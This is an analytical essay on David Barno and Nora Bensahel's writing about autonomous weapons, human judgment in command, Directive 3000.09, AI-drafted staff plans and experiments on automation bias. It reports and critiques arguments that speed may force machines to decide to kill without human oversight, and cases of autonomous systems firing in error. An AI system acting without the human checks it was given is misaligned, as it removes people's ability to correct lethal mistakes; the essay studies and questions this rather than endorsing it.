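# David Barno and Nora Bensahel on autonomous weapons and human judgment in command

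## Who Barno and Bensahel are, and what the argument over autonomous weapons is about

David Barno, a retired lieutenant general of the US Army, and Nora Bensahel, a political scientist, write together about how the American military should prepare for future wars. They discuss autonomous weapons as one technology among many. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Governments, officers and campaigners disagree about how closely a person must be involved when such a weapon kills. Barno and Bensahel have addressed that question directly only in a few short passages. They have written far more about who should make which command decisions in a war, and how armies learn to make them better during the fighting.

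Barno served thirty years in the Army and commanded all US and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. After leaving active duty, he directed the Near East South Asia Center for Strategic Studies at the National Defense University. Bensahel holds a doctorate from Stanford University and spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, where they were publishing together on the defense budget by 2011. By 2016 both held posts at American University in Washington, according to the biographical notes in their book *The Future of the Army* (2016). They later moved to Johns Hopkins University.

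The Atlantic Council published that report, the earliest of Barno and Bensahel's main texts on the subject, in September 2016. It gives the Army recommendations for three periods from 2016 to 2040 and beyond, and near the end it discusses robots in infantry combat and artificial intelligence in headquarters. *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) comes from their monthly column for the online magazine War on the Rocks. It discusses how a group of new technologies may change war and contains their most direct statement about machines that decide to kill people. Their book *Adaptation under Fire*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020, examines how militaries change in wartime and why some fail to.

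When the column appeared, killing by autonomous weapons was still mostly in the future. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, about two years before the article, that was probably the first in which autonomous drones killed people. Ten drones flew into a field where, according to their Ukrainian maker, AI identified the targets, and at least two soldiers died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law fits such an attack badly because it governs human decisions, and he urged the governments due to meet in Geneva the following week to act on a treaty.

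The Pentagon is building an organization to field unmanned weapons in large numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want a single four-star headquarters to oversee the military's scattered drone efforts. They want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

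Much of the disagreement is about when a person has to decide. A commander authorizes an attack, an operator switches a weapon on, and then the weapon fires. Some people think a careful human decision at either of the first two steps is enough. Others want a person to decide, or at least be able to refuse, at the moment of firing.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a human as in, on or out of "the loop", and a ship's gun shows the differences. Since 1980 the US Navy has mounted the Phalanx, a large rapid-firing gun, on its ships to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a sailor normally controls the gun directly. If more threats come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on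 an automatic mode that lets the gun engage them by itself. Suppose, simplifying a little, that the crew can set the gun in three ways.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The radar detects an incoming missile and the computer aims the gun, but the gun does not fire until a sailor approves. On this setting the gun is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack without further action by its operator.

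With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The crew switches the gun to automatic, and it picks out and fires at each missile in turn. A sailor follows the display and can use a cutoff switch to stop the gun if a friendly helicopter strays into the line of fire.

With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. The gun and its software may be the same as before. There may be nobody at the display, or the shooting may be over before the person there can understand what is happening.

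So whether someone is on the loop or out of it depends on time as much as on equipment. A sailor who has a cutoff switch but only one second to notice a mistake is effectively out of the loop, despite being on it according to the manual. Similarly, a sailor who approves every prompt without looking meets the definition of being in the loop but adds nothing to the decision.

### The decision cycle

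Time matters this much because of the decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, judging, deciding and acting in a fight. Military writers usually trace the idea to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. On the ship, the radar detects a missile, and a person or program works out whether it is hostile and how soon it will hit. After the decision to fire, the gun fires, the radar shows the result, and the cycle starts over.

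Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sailor must approve every shot a ship fires at incoming missiles. The radar picks up the missiles three kilometers away and they fly at 300 meters a second, so the crew has ten seconds. If the sailor needs four seconds to judge and approve each shot, the ship can answer two missiles in time, and if five arrive together, three get through. A computer that needs half a second for each can deal with all five in two and a half seconds. Counting the time the gun spends shooting would narrow the gap but not close it. Better training might cut the sailor's time to three seconds, which would allow the ship to answer one more missile.

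Being faster than the enemy matters more than being fast in absolute terms. Whoever completes a cycle first changes the situation that the other side is still judging, so the slower side's order fits circumstances that no longer exist, and it has to start observing again from a worse position. An attacker who knows how long the crew takes can also send one more missile than the crew can answer. But the faster side can still judge wrongly. A program that mistakes an airliner for a missile will fire at it just as quickly, and the speed that saves the ship also removes the seconds in which a sailor might have caught the error.

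Headquarters also have decision cycles, which run over hours or days. Most of that time goes to the work of the battle staff, the officers who gather information, draft options and write orders for a commander. Software can shorten this work without controlling any weapons. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), the concern covers intelligence analysis and target identification as well as drones, and the result is less time between identifying a target and striking it. Geiss considers that a danger, but a commander facing a fast enemy may see it as the reason to buy the software.

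Horowitz worries more about AI in headquarters than in weapons. In an interview with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he points to the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence for senior commanders and may offer them increasingly specific courses of action. He sees a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a program more than its reliability warrants. Troops in the field have training and standard procedures to guard against it, but he doubts that senior leaders always do. This objection is at least as relevant to Barno and Bensahel as any about armed drones, because they called for AI in this kind of staff work in their 2016 report.

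### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the American rules on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon updated it on January 25, 2023, citing advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment. But in the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) describes the directive's core as unchanged.

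US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has as its central standard that people must exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, notes that this is a design requirement, so the weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must also pass testing to show that it works as intended. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them, and they must be usable in compliance with the law of war.

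The exceptions to senior review are broad. Horowitz lists non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships, so the Phalanx is exempt. Cyber weapons are also exempt, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis that the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 update. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research and prototyping.

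The directive also does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz writes that his office left the phrase out on purpose. The ship's gun shows how that requirement differs from the directive's standard of human judgment. A commander has authorized the gun to protect the ship, and an operator has judged the situation serious enough to turn on the automatic mode. Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgment, although nobody approves the individual shots. He goes further with an imagined air-to-air missile for use where the enemy jams communications. A commander authorizes force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile then searches for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. The human is out of the loop, but Horowitz holds that the directive's standard can still be met because accountable people made informed decisions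 beforehand.

The value of those earlier decisions depends on what the weapon is likely to encounter. Near a warship under attack, almost nothing except missiles flies fast and straight at the hull, so a crew that turns on the automatic mode knows roughly what it is agreeing to. Horowitz accepts this point, and thinks an autonomous tank, which could encounter almost anything, would probably need much more human oversight and a narrower mission. The word "appropriate" is broad enough to cover both cases, so the Pentagon can work with the standard, but it frustrates anyone who wants to know what it forbids.

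Officials describe the rule inconsistently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz is more reliable on the wording, and CSIS had found that the phrase was missing from Pentagon policy even before the update. The official may have meant only that some person always authorizes the operation, which Horowitz also believes. He would stop using the term "loop" because it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not get. He is defending his own office's work, and he wants the military to field these weapons with fewer imagined obstacles. The older terms are still useful because, unlike "appropriate judgment", they specify whether anyone could have stopped a particular shot.

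The directive covers only how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate policy and international humanitarian law govern the decision to use force in a given attack, as Horowitz told Schneider. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

In 2026 both the president and Congress moved to change the rules. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a former Marine, objected to the haste. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes a letter in which he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

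Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition and that the committee tries to define it by requiring human supervision and a way to intervene or shut a weapon down. Read literally, the draft would move American policy toward requiring a human on the loop, and it would be hard for Horowitz's missile to meet that requirement. The House version left more to the Pentagon.

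Analysts disagree even about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend them to treat the whole kill chain (the linked steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some headquarters software under rules written for guns and missiles.

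The 90-day period ended in early September. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

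## The 2016 Army report and the 2020 book: what machines should do and what commanders must do

*The Future of the Army* came out in September 2016, almost four years after Directive 3000.09, but Barno and Bensahel do not discuss the directive where they recommend robots and artificial intelligence. The report covers how the Army should change by 2040, and most of its recommendations concern people. Robots and artificial intelligence get about two pages near the end, under the general principle that the Army should invest in advanced technology "not to replace its people" but to make them far more effective.

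Many Army leaders distrusted high technology at the time. In the late 1990s the Army had put its hopes in rapid, decisive operations, but it then spent more than a decade in close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Barno and Bensahel thought the distrust had gone too far. Their principle was partly meant to reassure soldiers that new machines would not replace them.

### Robots beside the infantry

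The robots are meant for the "last one hundred yards" of infantry combat, which technology had changed less than any other part of the battlefield. Barno and Bensahel expected robots to work as partners to soldiers in the decade or so after 2016, giving squads fire support and crewing small unmanned vehicles alongside manned ones. By 2040, robots "might also be able to operate independently", evacuating casualties under fire, providing close-in fire support, or "perhaps even" taking on some assault and breaching tasks. The purpose is to keep soldiers off the most dangerous ground.

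Barno and Bensahel do not define "independently", which matters more for some of these jobs than for others. A robot that drives itself to a wounded soldier and drags him back makes no decision to kill. Whether a robot providing fire support makes that decision depends on its orders. A squad leader who points out a window and tells the robot to fire at it keeps a human in the loop, but a robot told to cover a street and shoot whoever it takes for the enemy is an autonomous weapon. A robot assaulting a house would probably end up choosing its own targets too, since walls can block its radio link and the squad outside cannot see what it sees. Barno and Bensahel do not say who would choose its targets.

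Whether such a robot fits their principle depends on whether they meant the squad or the individual soldier. With the robot, the squad would fight better and lose fewer soldiers. But the first soldier through a door both takes the risk and decides whether the person inside is a fighter or a frightened resident. A robot enables him if it takes over only the risk, but replaces him if it also takes over the decision. So the independent assault robot fits the principle badly, at least if it picks its own targets. Barno and Bensahel's use of "might" and "perhaps even" suggests that they were forecasting here as much as recommending.

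Barno and Bensahel hedge much less about machines that shoot at projectiles. The Army had used a land version of the Phalanx gun to defend bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Barno and Bensahel wanted something similar that was small and mobile enough to travel with every battle formation. They also wanted all combat vehicles and aircraft to carry systems that detect incoming threats and destroy them automatically. So they were willing to let a weapon fire without approval for each shot when the target was a rocket. They never explain how far they would extend this to human targets in the close fight.

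### A staff built around AI

The second proposal concerns headquarters, where a battle staff usually drafts several courses of action (alternative plans) and compares them before the commander picks one. Barno and Bensahel suggested designing entirely new processes around AI, "removing people and time from analysis and course of action formulation". Software would analyze the mission and combine all the available battlefield data almost instantly. Then, "following human decisions", it would send the new orders through the command network.

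A person would still choose among the options before orders are issued, but few people, if any, would help turn the data into options. The proposal would replace staff officers. It fits the principle only if the person technology should enable is the commander.

Part of it has already happened. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that, with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who described a similar division of labor in March 2026. He said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI tools can cut some of the work before that decision from hours or days to seconds.

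### What the report asks of leaders

If people keep only the final decision, much depends on who they are and what habits they bring to it. Barno and Bensahel write more about this than about the machines. They thought the Army was training its officers out of independent judgment.

Part of the trouble was that senior leaders, fearing accidents, tried to prevent every possible mishap, on duty and off. At the report's launch, according to the American Security Project's *Event Recap*, Barno and Bensahel cited an Army guide that told soldiers to look both ways before crossing the street while playing Pokémon Go. They objected that officers who aren't trusted with small risks do not learn to handle large ones. The Army's official philosophy in war, mission command, cannot work without that trust, because it means giving subordinates the aim and leaving them to judge how to reach it.

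Barno and Bensahel's remedy was to bring back "power down", a practice that Lieutenant General Walter Ulmer pioneered in the late 1970s in reaction to micromanagement during and after Vietnam. Junior leaders would make more decisions, in barracks as well as in combat. Technology had encouraged the opposite, because a general who can watch a squad on live drone video can also start giving it orders. They cite a 2014 Army study in which 41 percent of junior sergeants did not believe they had the power to make decisions. They also expected an enemy to disrupt the Army's communications, leaving young officers and sergeants to decide alone after years of asking permission.

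They also wanted less deference to rank, because when junior officers stay silent in a planning meeting, the commander hears fewer options and objections. They concede that nobody wants a lieutenant to argue about orders in a firefight.

Barno and Bensahel report that in the 1980s the Army paid in full for as many as 7,000 officers a year to attend civilian graduate school, but by 2014 for only 600 to 700. Even after allowing for a smaller Army, they put the decline at a factor of six. They valued civilian degrees above military ones because officers in a military classroom share much the same background. But graduate study tends to fall at the age when an officer should be commanding a company, and missing that command hurts the chance of promotion. The figures measure how much of this education the Army funded, and it is harder to measure whether its officers' judgment got worse as a result.

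The last demand on commanders is honesty. In 2015 Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College published *Lying to Ourselves*, a study of how officers report to their superiors. They found it "literally impossible" for officers to meet every requirement from higher headquarters. Because admitting failure was professionally unacceptable, officers reported doing things they had not done and found ways to excuse the false reports. Barno and Bensahel wanted senior leaders to cut the impossible requirements as well as preach integrity.

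This part of the report is about honesty among officers. Barno and Bensahel do not say who is accountable when a robot shoots the wrong person or a program drafts a disastrous plan. Others have since made legal proposals on command responsibility for autonomous weapons. The War College findings bear on AI in a way the report does not explore. Software that combines "all available" data will take in false readiness reports along with true ones, while an experienced staff officer may know which battalion's numbers to doubt.

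### How armies adapt, and one general who did not

*Adaptation under Fire* places the same concern with judgment within a general account of war. Barno and Bensahel argue that militaries always predict the next war wrongly, so they need to change quickly once it starts. In *Falling into the Adaptation Gap* (2020), their summary of the book, they call the difference between the predicted war and the real one the "adaptation gap". They think this gap is growing and that the US military is not adaptable enough to close it.

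The book explains success and failure through doctrine, technology and leadership. Doctrine is an army's written guidance on how to fight. It will be partly wrong, so it helps most when it leaves room for initiative. The book compares how the German and French armies of 1939 handled this. Technology helps if troops can alter it and their service will buy what they need. In Iraq, soldiers and marines used their maintenance shops to build makeshift armor against roadside bombs. But the Army and Marine Corps resisted for several years before buying purpose-built armored trucks, until Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened.

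In *Land Power Library*, a review for the Australian Army's research center, Marlow reports the book's view that leadership matters most, and that strong leaders can make up for poor doctrine and technology while weak leaders cannot.

General George Casey is their main example of a leader who failed to adapt. He commanded coalition forces in Iraq from 2004 to 2007 and planned to train Iraqi forces, hand the fighting over to them and bring American troops home. He kept to this plan even as violence rose. Barno and Bensahel write that he never revisited his fundamental assumptions about the campaign, which made effective counterinsurgency impossible. One of his brigade commanders, Colonel Sean MacFarland, changed course. In Ramadi in 2006, MacFarland moved troops out of large bases into small outposts in the city and made allies of local tribal leaders. Greenwald (2021), in *Adaptation Under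 Fire*, a review for *Joint Force Quarterly*, notes that Barno and Bensahel praise MacFarland for applying classic counterinsurgency methods before the Army published its new manual on them.

The contrast is less clear than it looks because Barno and Bensahel leave out politics, as Joshua Huminski objects in a review for Diplomatic Courier. Officials in Washington did not want to admit that there was an insurgency in Iraq, which made it hard for any general to plan against one. The criticism is fair, but commanders still share the blame because they are also supposed to tell their superiors when a plan is failing.

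Casey had a large staff, but he misunderstood what kind of war he was fighting. If his staff had drafted plans ten times faster from the same misunderstanding, he would have had more plans of the same kind. Barno and Bensahel do not draw this lesson about AI, but it follows from their account, and it is a reason not to expect too much from their own staff proposal.

Barno and Bensahel say little about AI directly in the book. They include a chapter on the challenges of future war but none on AI or autonomy, and Greenwald describes the discussion of the future as concentrating on space and cyberspace. In their summary, they mention autonomous systems and AI in one sentence, listing them with hypersonic and directed-energy weapons as things that make the next war hard to predict. Greenwald, Huminski and Marlow report no position in their reviews on whether machines should choose human targets.

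Greenwald lists two relevant recommendations, that future commanders should know more about technology and that all military technology should work without networks or satellite links. The second could count against a headquarters that cannot plan without a distant data center, but it could also favor weapons that keep fighting when the enemy jams their link to an operator. The easiest way to build such weapons is to let them choose targets themselves.

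### If AI drafts the options, does the commander still judge?

The staff proposal assumes that the human at the end of the process makes a real decision. Several recent experiments test parts of that assumption, but none involves a general working with an AI staff in wartime.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets for automation bias in May 2025. Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worries about the same bias in senior leaders. Each cadet looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who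 had taken the same test in 2022.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages seem to count all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate 8.3 percent for cadets, about half the public's 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Military education may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but they could not isolate its effect.

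Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time and the public 45.1 percent, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This second result is doubtful because anyone who kept their first answer seems to count as having rejected the advice, even if that answer was already right. The figures support this reading. The AI was right in about half of the 516 cadet rounds, so the 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of those, yet the same cadets had averaged 77 percent correct in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

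*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers better evidence of distrust. It describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and made participants evaluate them more thoughtfully. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a smaller Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot or hold fire. AI labels on the screen made no detectable difference, whether they were right or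 wrong.

These results are more reassuring about soldiers who approve or refuse a single target than about commanders. The Australian cadets could see the man and his rifle, and the West Point cadets could check the wings against a guide. A general choosing among three plans for a corps has no such picture to check, because most of what he knows about the battle has come through the same system that generated the plans.

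The closest evidence on planning is thin and comes from war games at the Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game in July 2025 in which one team of staff officers could use Donovan, a planning tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the officers noticed this about half an hour into play, one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. In another exercise that month, students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan, which the AI's output did not mention either.

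Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call this evidence anecdotal. But they also argue that such systems inherently cannot reason about unprecedented situations, which is far too strong a conclusion to draw from two games with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. A current model might well have caught the resource limits and raised Taiwan. The deference is harder to fix with a better model. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so an AI staff that is nearly always right may be the hardest kind to overrule.

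The case for AI staffs is still good. Human staffs are slow and often wrong, as an Air Force experiment in 2025 showed. Six company teams and one military team brought planning tools to a simulated battle in Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators worked with them and kept the final decision. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, only 48 percent of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable.

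Those numbers come from the Air Force's public affairs office, and the 97 percent is for the best tool. Organizers also had to simulate the weather by hand. In an earlier round of the series, only 70 percent of one program's recommendations were valid before an adjustment that would have taken them above 90, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Even if these results are considerably overstated, the gap between the best tool and the human planners is wide. Commanders have always chosen among options that somebody else drafted, and nobody thinks a colonel has taken over command when a general picks one of the colonel's three plans.

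But the general can ask the colonel what he left out and why, and the general was once a staff officer himself. Officers learn to judge plans partly by drafting them and having superiors criticize them. If AI does the drafting, the commanders of 2040 may have had much less of that practice. Barno and Bensahel wanted better-educated officers who think for themselves, and they also wanted to take people out of the analysis, but they do not discuss how the second goal might undermine the first.

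Whether people think through a problem before or after consulting the software may matter as much as the software's quality. The West Point cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, and few of them then followed bad advice. The war-game team asked the machine first and got stuck on its plan. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but Wilcox and Metcalf also recommend, based on theirs, thinking about the problem before consulting the AI. In Barno and Bensahel's design, by contrast, the commander comes in after the software has drafted the options. One of the Air Force operators liked the AI because it gave "a solid starting point to build from".

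A headquarters could keep most of the benefit by having the commander and a few officers write down their own view of the situation, and what would prove it wrong, before they look at the machine's options. In the Air Force experiment, which saved 18 minutes, a commander could have spent ten of them thinking and still finished well ahead of a human staff. Those ten minutes would be much harder to justify against an enemy whose AI also plans in under a minute, and by 2018 Barno and Bensahel were asking whether that kind of pressure might force people out of the decision altogether.

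## The 2018 column: when speed may force humans out of the decision

Barno and Bensahel discuss that question in one paragraph of *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which appeared on June 19, 2018. They open the column with He Lei, a retiring Chinese general who had called his army's lack of combat experience its greatest weakness. They thought America's long combat experience could be a weakness too, because officers tend to expect the next war to resemble the last. The title comes from Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, who argued that AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new fields were together transforming society at unprecedented speed. Barno and Bensahel apply the idea to war under five headings: space and cyberspace, AI and robotics, masses of cheap weapons, new high-technology weapons such as hypersonic missiles, and secret inventions that nobody can plan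 for.

### What they wrote about machines that kill

In the column's paragraph on AI, Barno and Bensahel note that leading people in the field have warned about its dangers. They write that operations using AI may unfold so quickly that responding effectively requires taking humans out of the decision cycle. They call letting machines decide to kill people "fraught with moral peril", but say it "may become necessary to survive on the future battlefield, let alone to win". They expect adversaries to race to use these capabilities.

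This goes further than the 2016 report, because the column is about targeting people, while the only weapons in the report that clearly fire without approval for each shot are aimed at rockets and other incoming threats. Taken literally, removing humans from the decision cycle also goes beyond moving them from "in the loop" to "on the loop", since a sailor who can shut the weapon off is still part of the cycle. But Barno and Bensahel are making a prediction, qualified both times with "may", and they do not recommend that the Pentagon remove humans from the cycle.

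They also do not explain what the moral peril is. They might mean that machines would kill the wrong people more often, or that it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine, however accurate it is. Better software could fix the first problem but not the second. The Cove's summary of the column for Australian soldiers kept the point about speed but left out the moral peril and the claim of necessity.

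Barno and Bensahel make their recommendation on autonomy in the next paragraph, in firmer terms. Drawing on T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel who writes about cheap weapons, they say the US military "must" move from a few very expensive weapons toward many smaller and cheaper ones, especially masses of autonomous drones that attack in swarms. They do not mention moral peril there, and they do not define "autonomous", which could describe a drone that steers itself to a target a person has chosen or one that chooses its own target.

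Barno and Bensahel propose no safeguard or rule for either kind of drone and do not mention Directive 3000.09. They advise military leaders to think more imaginatively, partly by reading fiction about future wars.

### From speed to necessity

The argument in the AI paragraph has four steps:

1. AI may make fighting too fast for people to respond in time.
2. Adversaries will race to use it.
3. A force that keeps a person in every decision may therefore lose.
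4. So letting machines decide to kill may become necessary.

Barno and Bensahel state each of these claims except that the slower force may lose, which readers must infer. They give no examples or figures for any of them, which is unsurprising in a column that covers five large subjects in a few pages, so the claims need separate support.

There is now good evidence that some fighting is too fast for unaided people. US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told lawmakers in May 2026 that human operators alone cannot respond quickly enough to drone swarms, according to New Kerala's *Drones and AI Will Define Future Warfare, US Army Warns Lawmakers* (2026). But he asked for AI-assisted decisions, which need not remove the human. The trend is clearest in cyberspace. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a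 month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to an industry tracker cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Defenders who wait for a person to review each repair may act too late.

Barno and Bensahel state the claim about adversaries most confidently, using "will" instead of "may". Their closest support for it is a remark elsewhere in the column that China can adopt new weapons without the cost of maintaining so many old ones, and without democratic oversight. That helps explain why China might buy such weapons sooner, but not why it would let them decide whom to kill. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), by James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, adds some evidence. ("OODA loop" is Boyd's name for the decision cycle.) It describes an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper whose writers expect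 machines increasingly to replace human observation and judgment in command. They are researchers, so their article is weaker evidence than an order or a fielded weapon would be.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that Barno and Bensahel never state, that a force has no other way to keep up.

### How many seconds a person has

Suppose a radar detects a missile 25 kilometers from a base. The missile would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 meters a second, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 meters a second. If ten missiles come at once and one operator must judge each separately, the operator has about 8 seconds per missile at the slower speed and 2.5 seconds at the faster one. In practice the operator would have less time, because the interceptors need time to reach the missiles.

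In April 2026, ARI, an American technology policy group, published estimates of how long such a judgment takes. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The estimates rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so they are only a rough guide to air defense. Still, they suggest our operator could make some kind of decision about each of the slower missiles but not the faster ones.

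There are other remedies besides removing the operator. If ten operators each handled one missile, each would have the full 25 seconds. A radar that detected the fast missiles at 100 kilometers would give a single operator ten seconds for each. The operator could also approve all ten targets together, with 25 seconds for that one decision. This would keep a human in the loop, provided the system fired at nothing else.

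Large numbers of weapons overwhelm most of these remedies. If one operator first saw a hundred drones at five kilometers, flying at only 50 meters a second, the operator would have 100 seconds before they arrived, or one second for each. So the cheap swarms that Barno and Bensahel discuss in a separate paragraph may be a stronger reason to accept their claim about speed than fast missiles are.

The calculation supports automatic defense against missiles and drones, which Barno and Bensahel had already called for in 2016. It gives much weaker support to machines that choose human targets. In a planned strike on an enemy headquarters, for example, staff officers study the building for hours, a commander approves the attack in the evening, and aircraft carry it out the next morning. Another ten minutes of human review would rarely matter, because no missile is incoming. If the target is a truck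 that may drive away, the commander usually has minutes to decide. Boyd himself, as Johnson notes, thought that the cycle slows at higher levels of an organization and that the quick decisions of small units have to fit within this slower rhythm.

Armies can also create the time pressure themselves. The Cipher Brief cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. According to that reporting, commanders pushed operators to strike at a high pace, and the operators approved names they could not properly check. The article presents this as what happens to human review under operational pressure.

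A defender of the speed argument could answer that pace wins wars even when no single strike is urgent. A side that finds and hits a thousand real targets a day will usually beat one that manages a hundred. ARI describes reports that AI helped American forces in the 2026 war with Iran strike at a rate that human planners alone could not have sustained, but it also notes documented targeting errors in the same operations. The advantage is real, but militaries should try to gain it by finding targets faster and hiring more people to check them before they consider dropping the checks.

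ARI thinks jamming is the strongest argument for removing the human, though Barno and Bensahel do not mention it in the column. But ARI also points out that nobody can call back a weapon that makes a mistake once the enemy has cut the link.

### A race, a permission and a faster mistake

If American planners remove humans from the decision because they expect China to, Chinese planners will see this and have more reason to do the same. Johnson reports that several scholars expect self-fulfilling spirals of this kind to undermine deterrence. Barno and Bensahel could correctly reply that unilateral American restraint would not stop China. The objection about spirals shows that both sides could gain from a verifiable agreement, but not that either should hold back without one. It is also weaker for short-range defenses, since a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles is unlikely to alarm a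 country that does not plan to fire any.

The risk is greatest with nuclear weapons. In the TNSR podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Michael Horowitz discusses the dangers of machine-speed conflict for states unsure their nuclear forces would survive a first attack. Such a state has reason to launch early, and faster conventional weapons give it less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

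Even if delegation to machines were necessary, that would not make it permissible. Soldiers at a checkpoint might be safer if they shot everyone who approached, but the law of war forbids it, and most people think the law is right. Barno and Bensahel acknowledge both the moral problem and the military pressure but do not say which should take priority. They may also overstate the pressure with the word "survive", since they are writing about a unit or an army surviving on the battlefield, and many armies have lost battles without their countries being destroyed. The best reply is that delegation need not break any rule. If a machine told fighters from civilians as well as a frightened soldier with two seconds to decide, using it could be lawful and might save lives on both sides. Whether a machine can do this depends on the weapon and the place, and has to be shown by tests, not inferred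 from military necessity.

Machines that act quickly can also make mistakes quickly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado jet. Its operator had less than ten seconds to act, according to ARI. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Later a director ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the system fired automatically and killed an American F-18 pilot. Patriot was meant to shoot down missiles and enemy aircraft, so limiting a weapon to such targets does not guarantee that it will spare friendly forces.

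Holding fire against a real missile also gets people killed. A fair comparison would count the people a system kills by mistake and the people it saves, then compare both numbers with those for human crews given the same amount of time. Barno and Bensahel offer no such comparison, and neither do Johnson and ARI.

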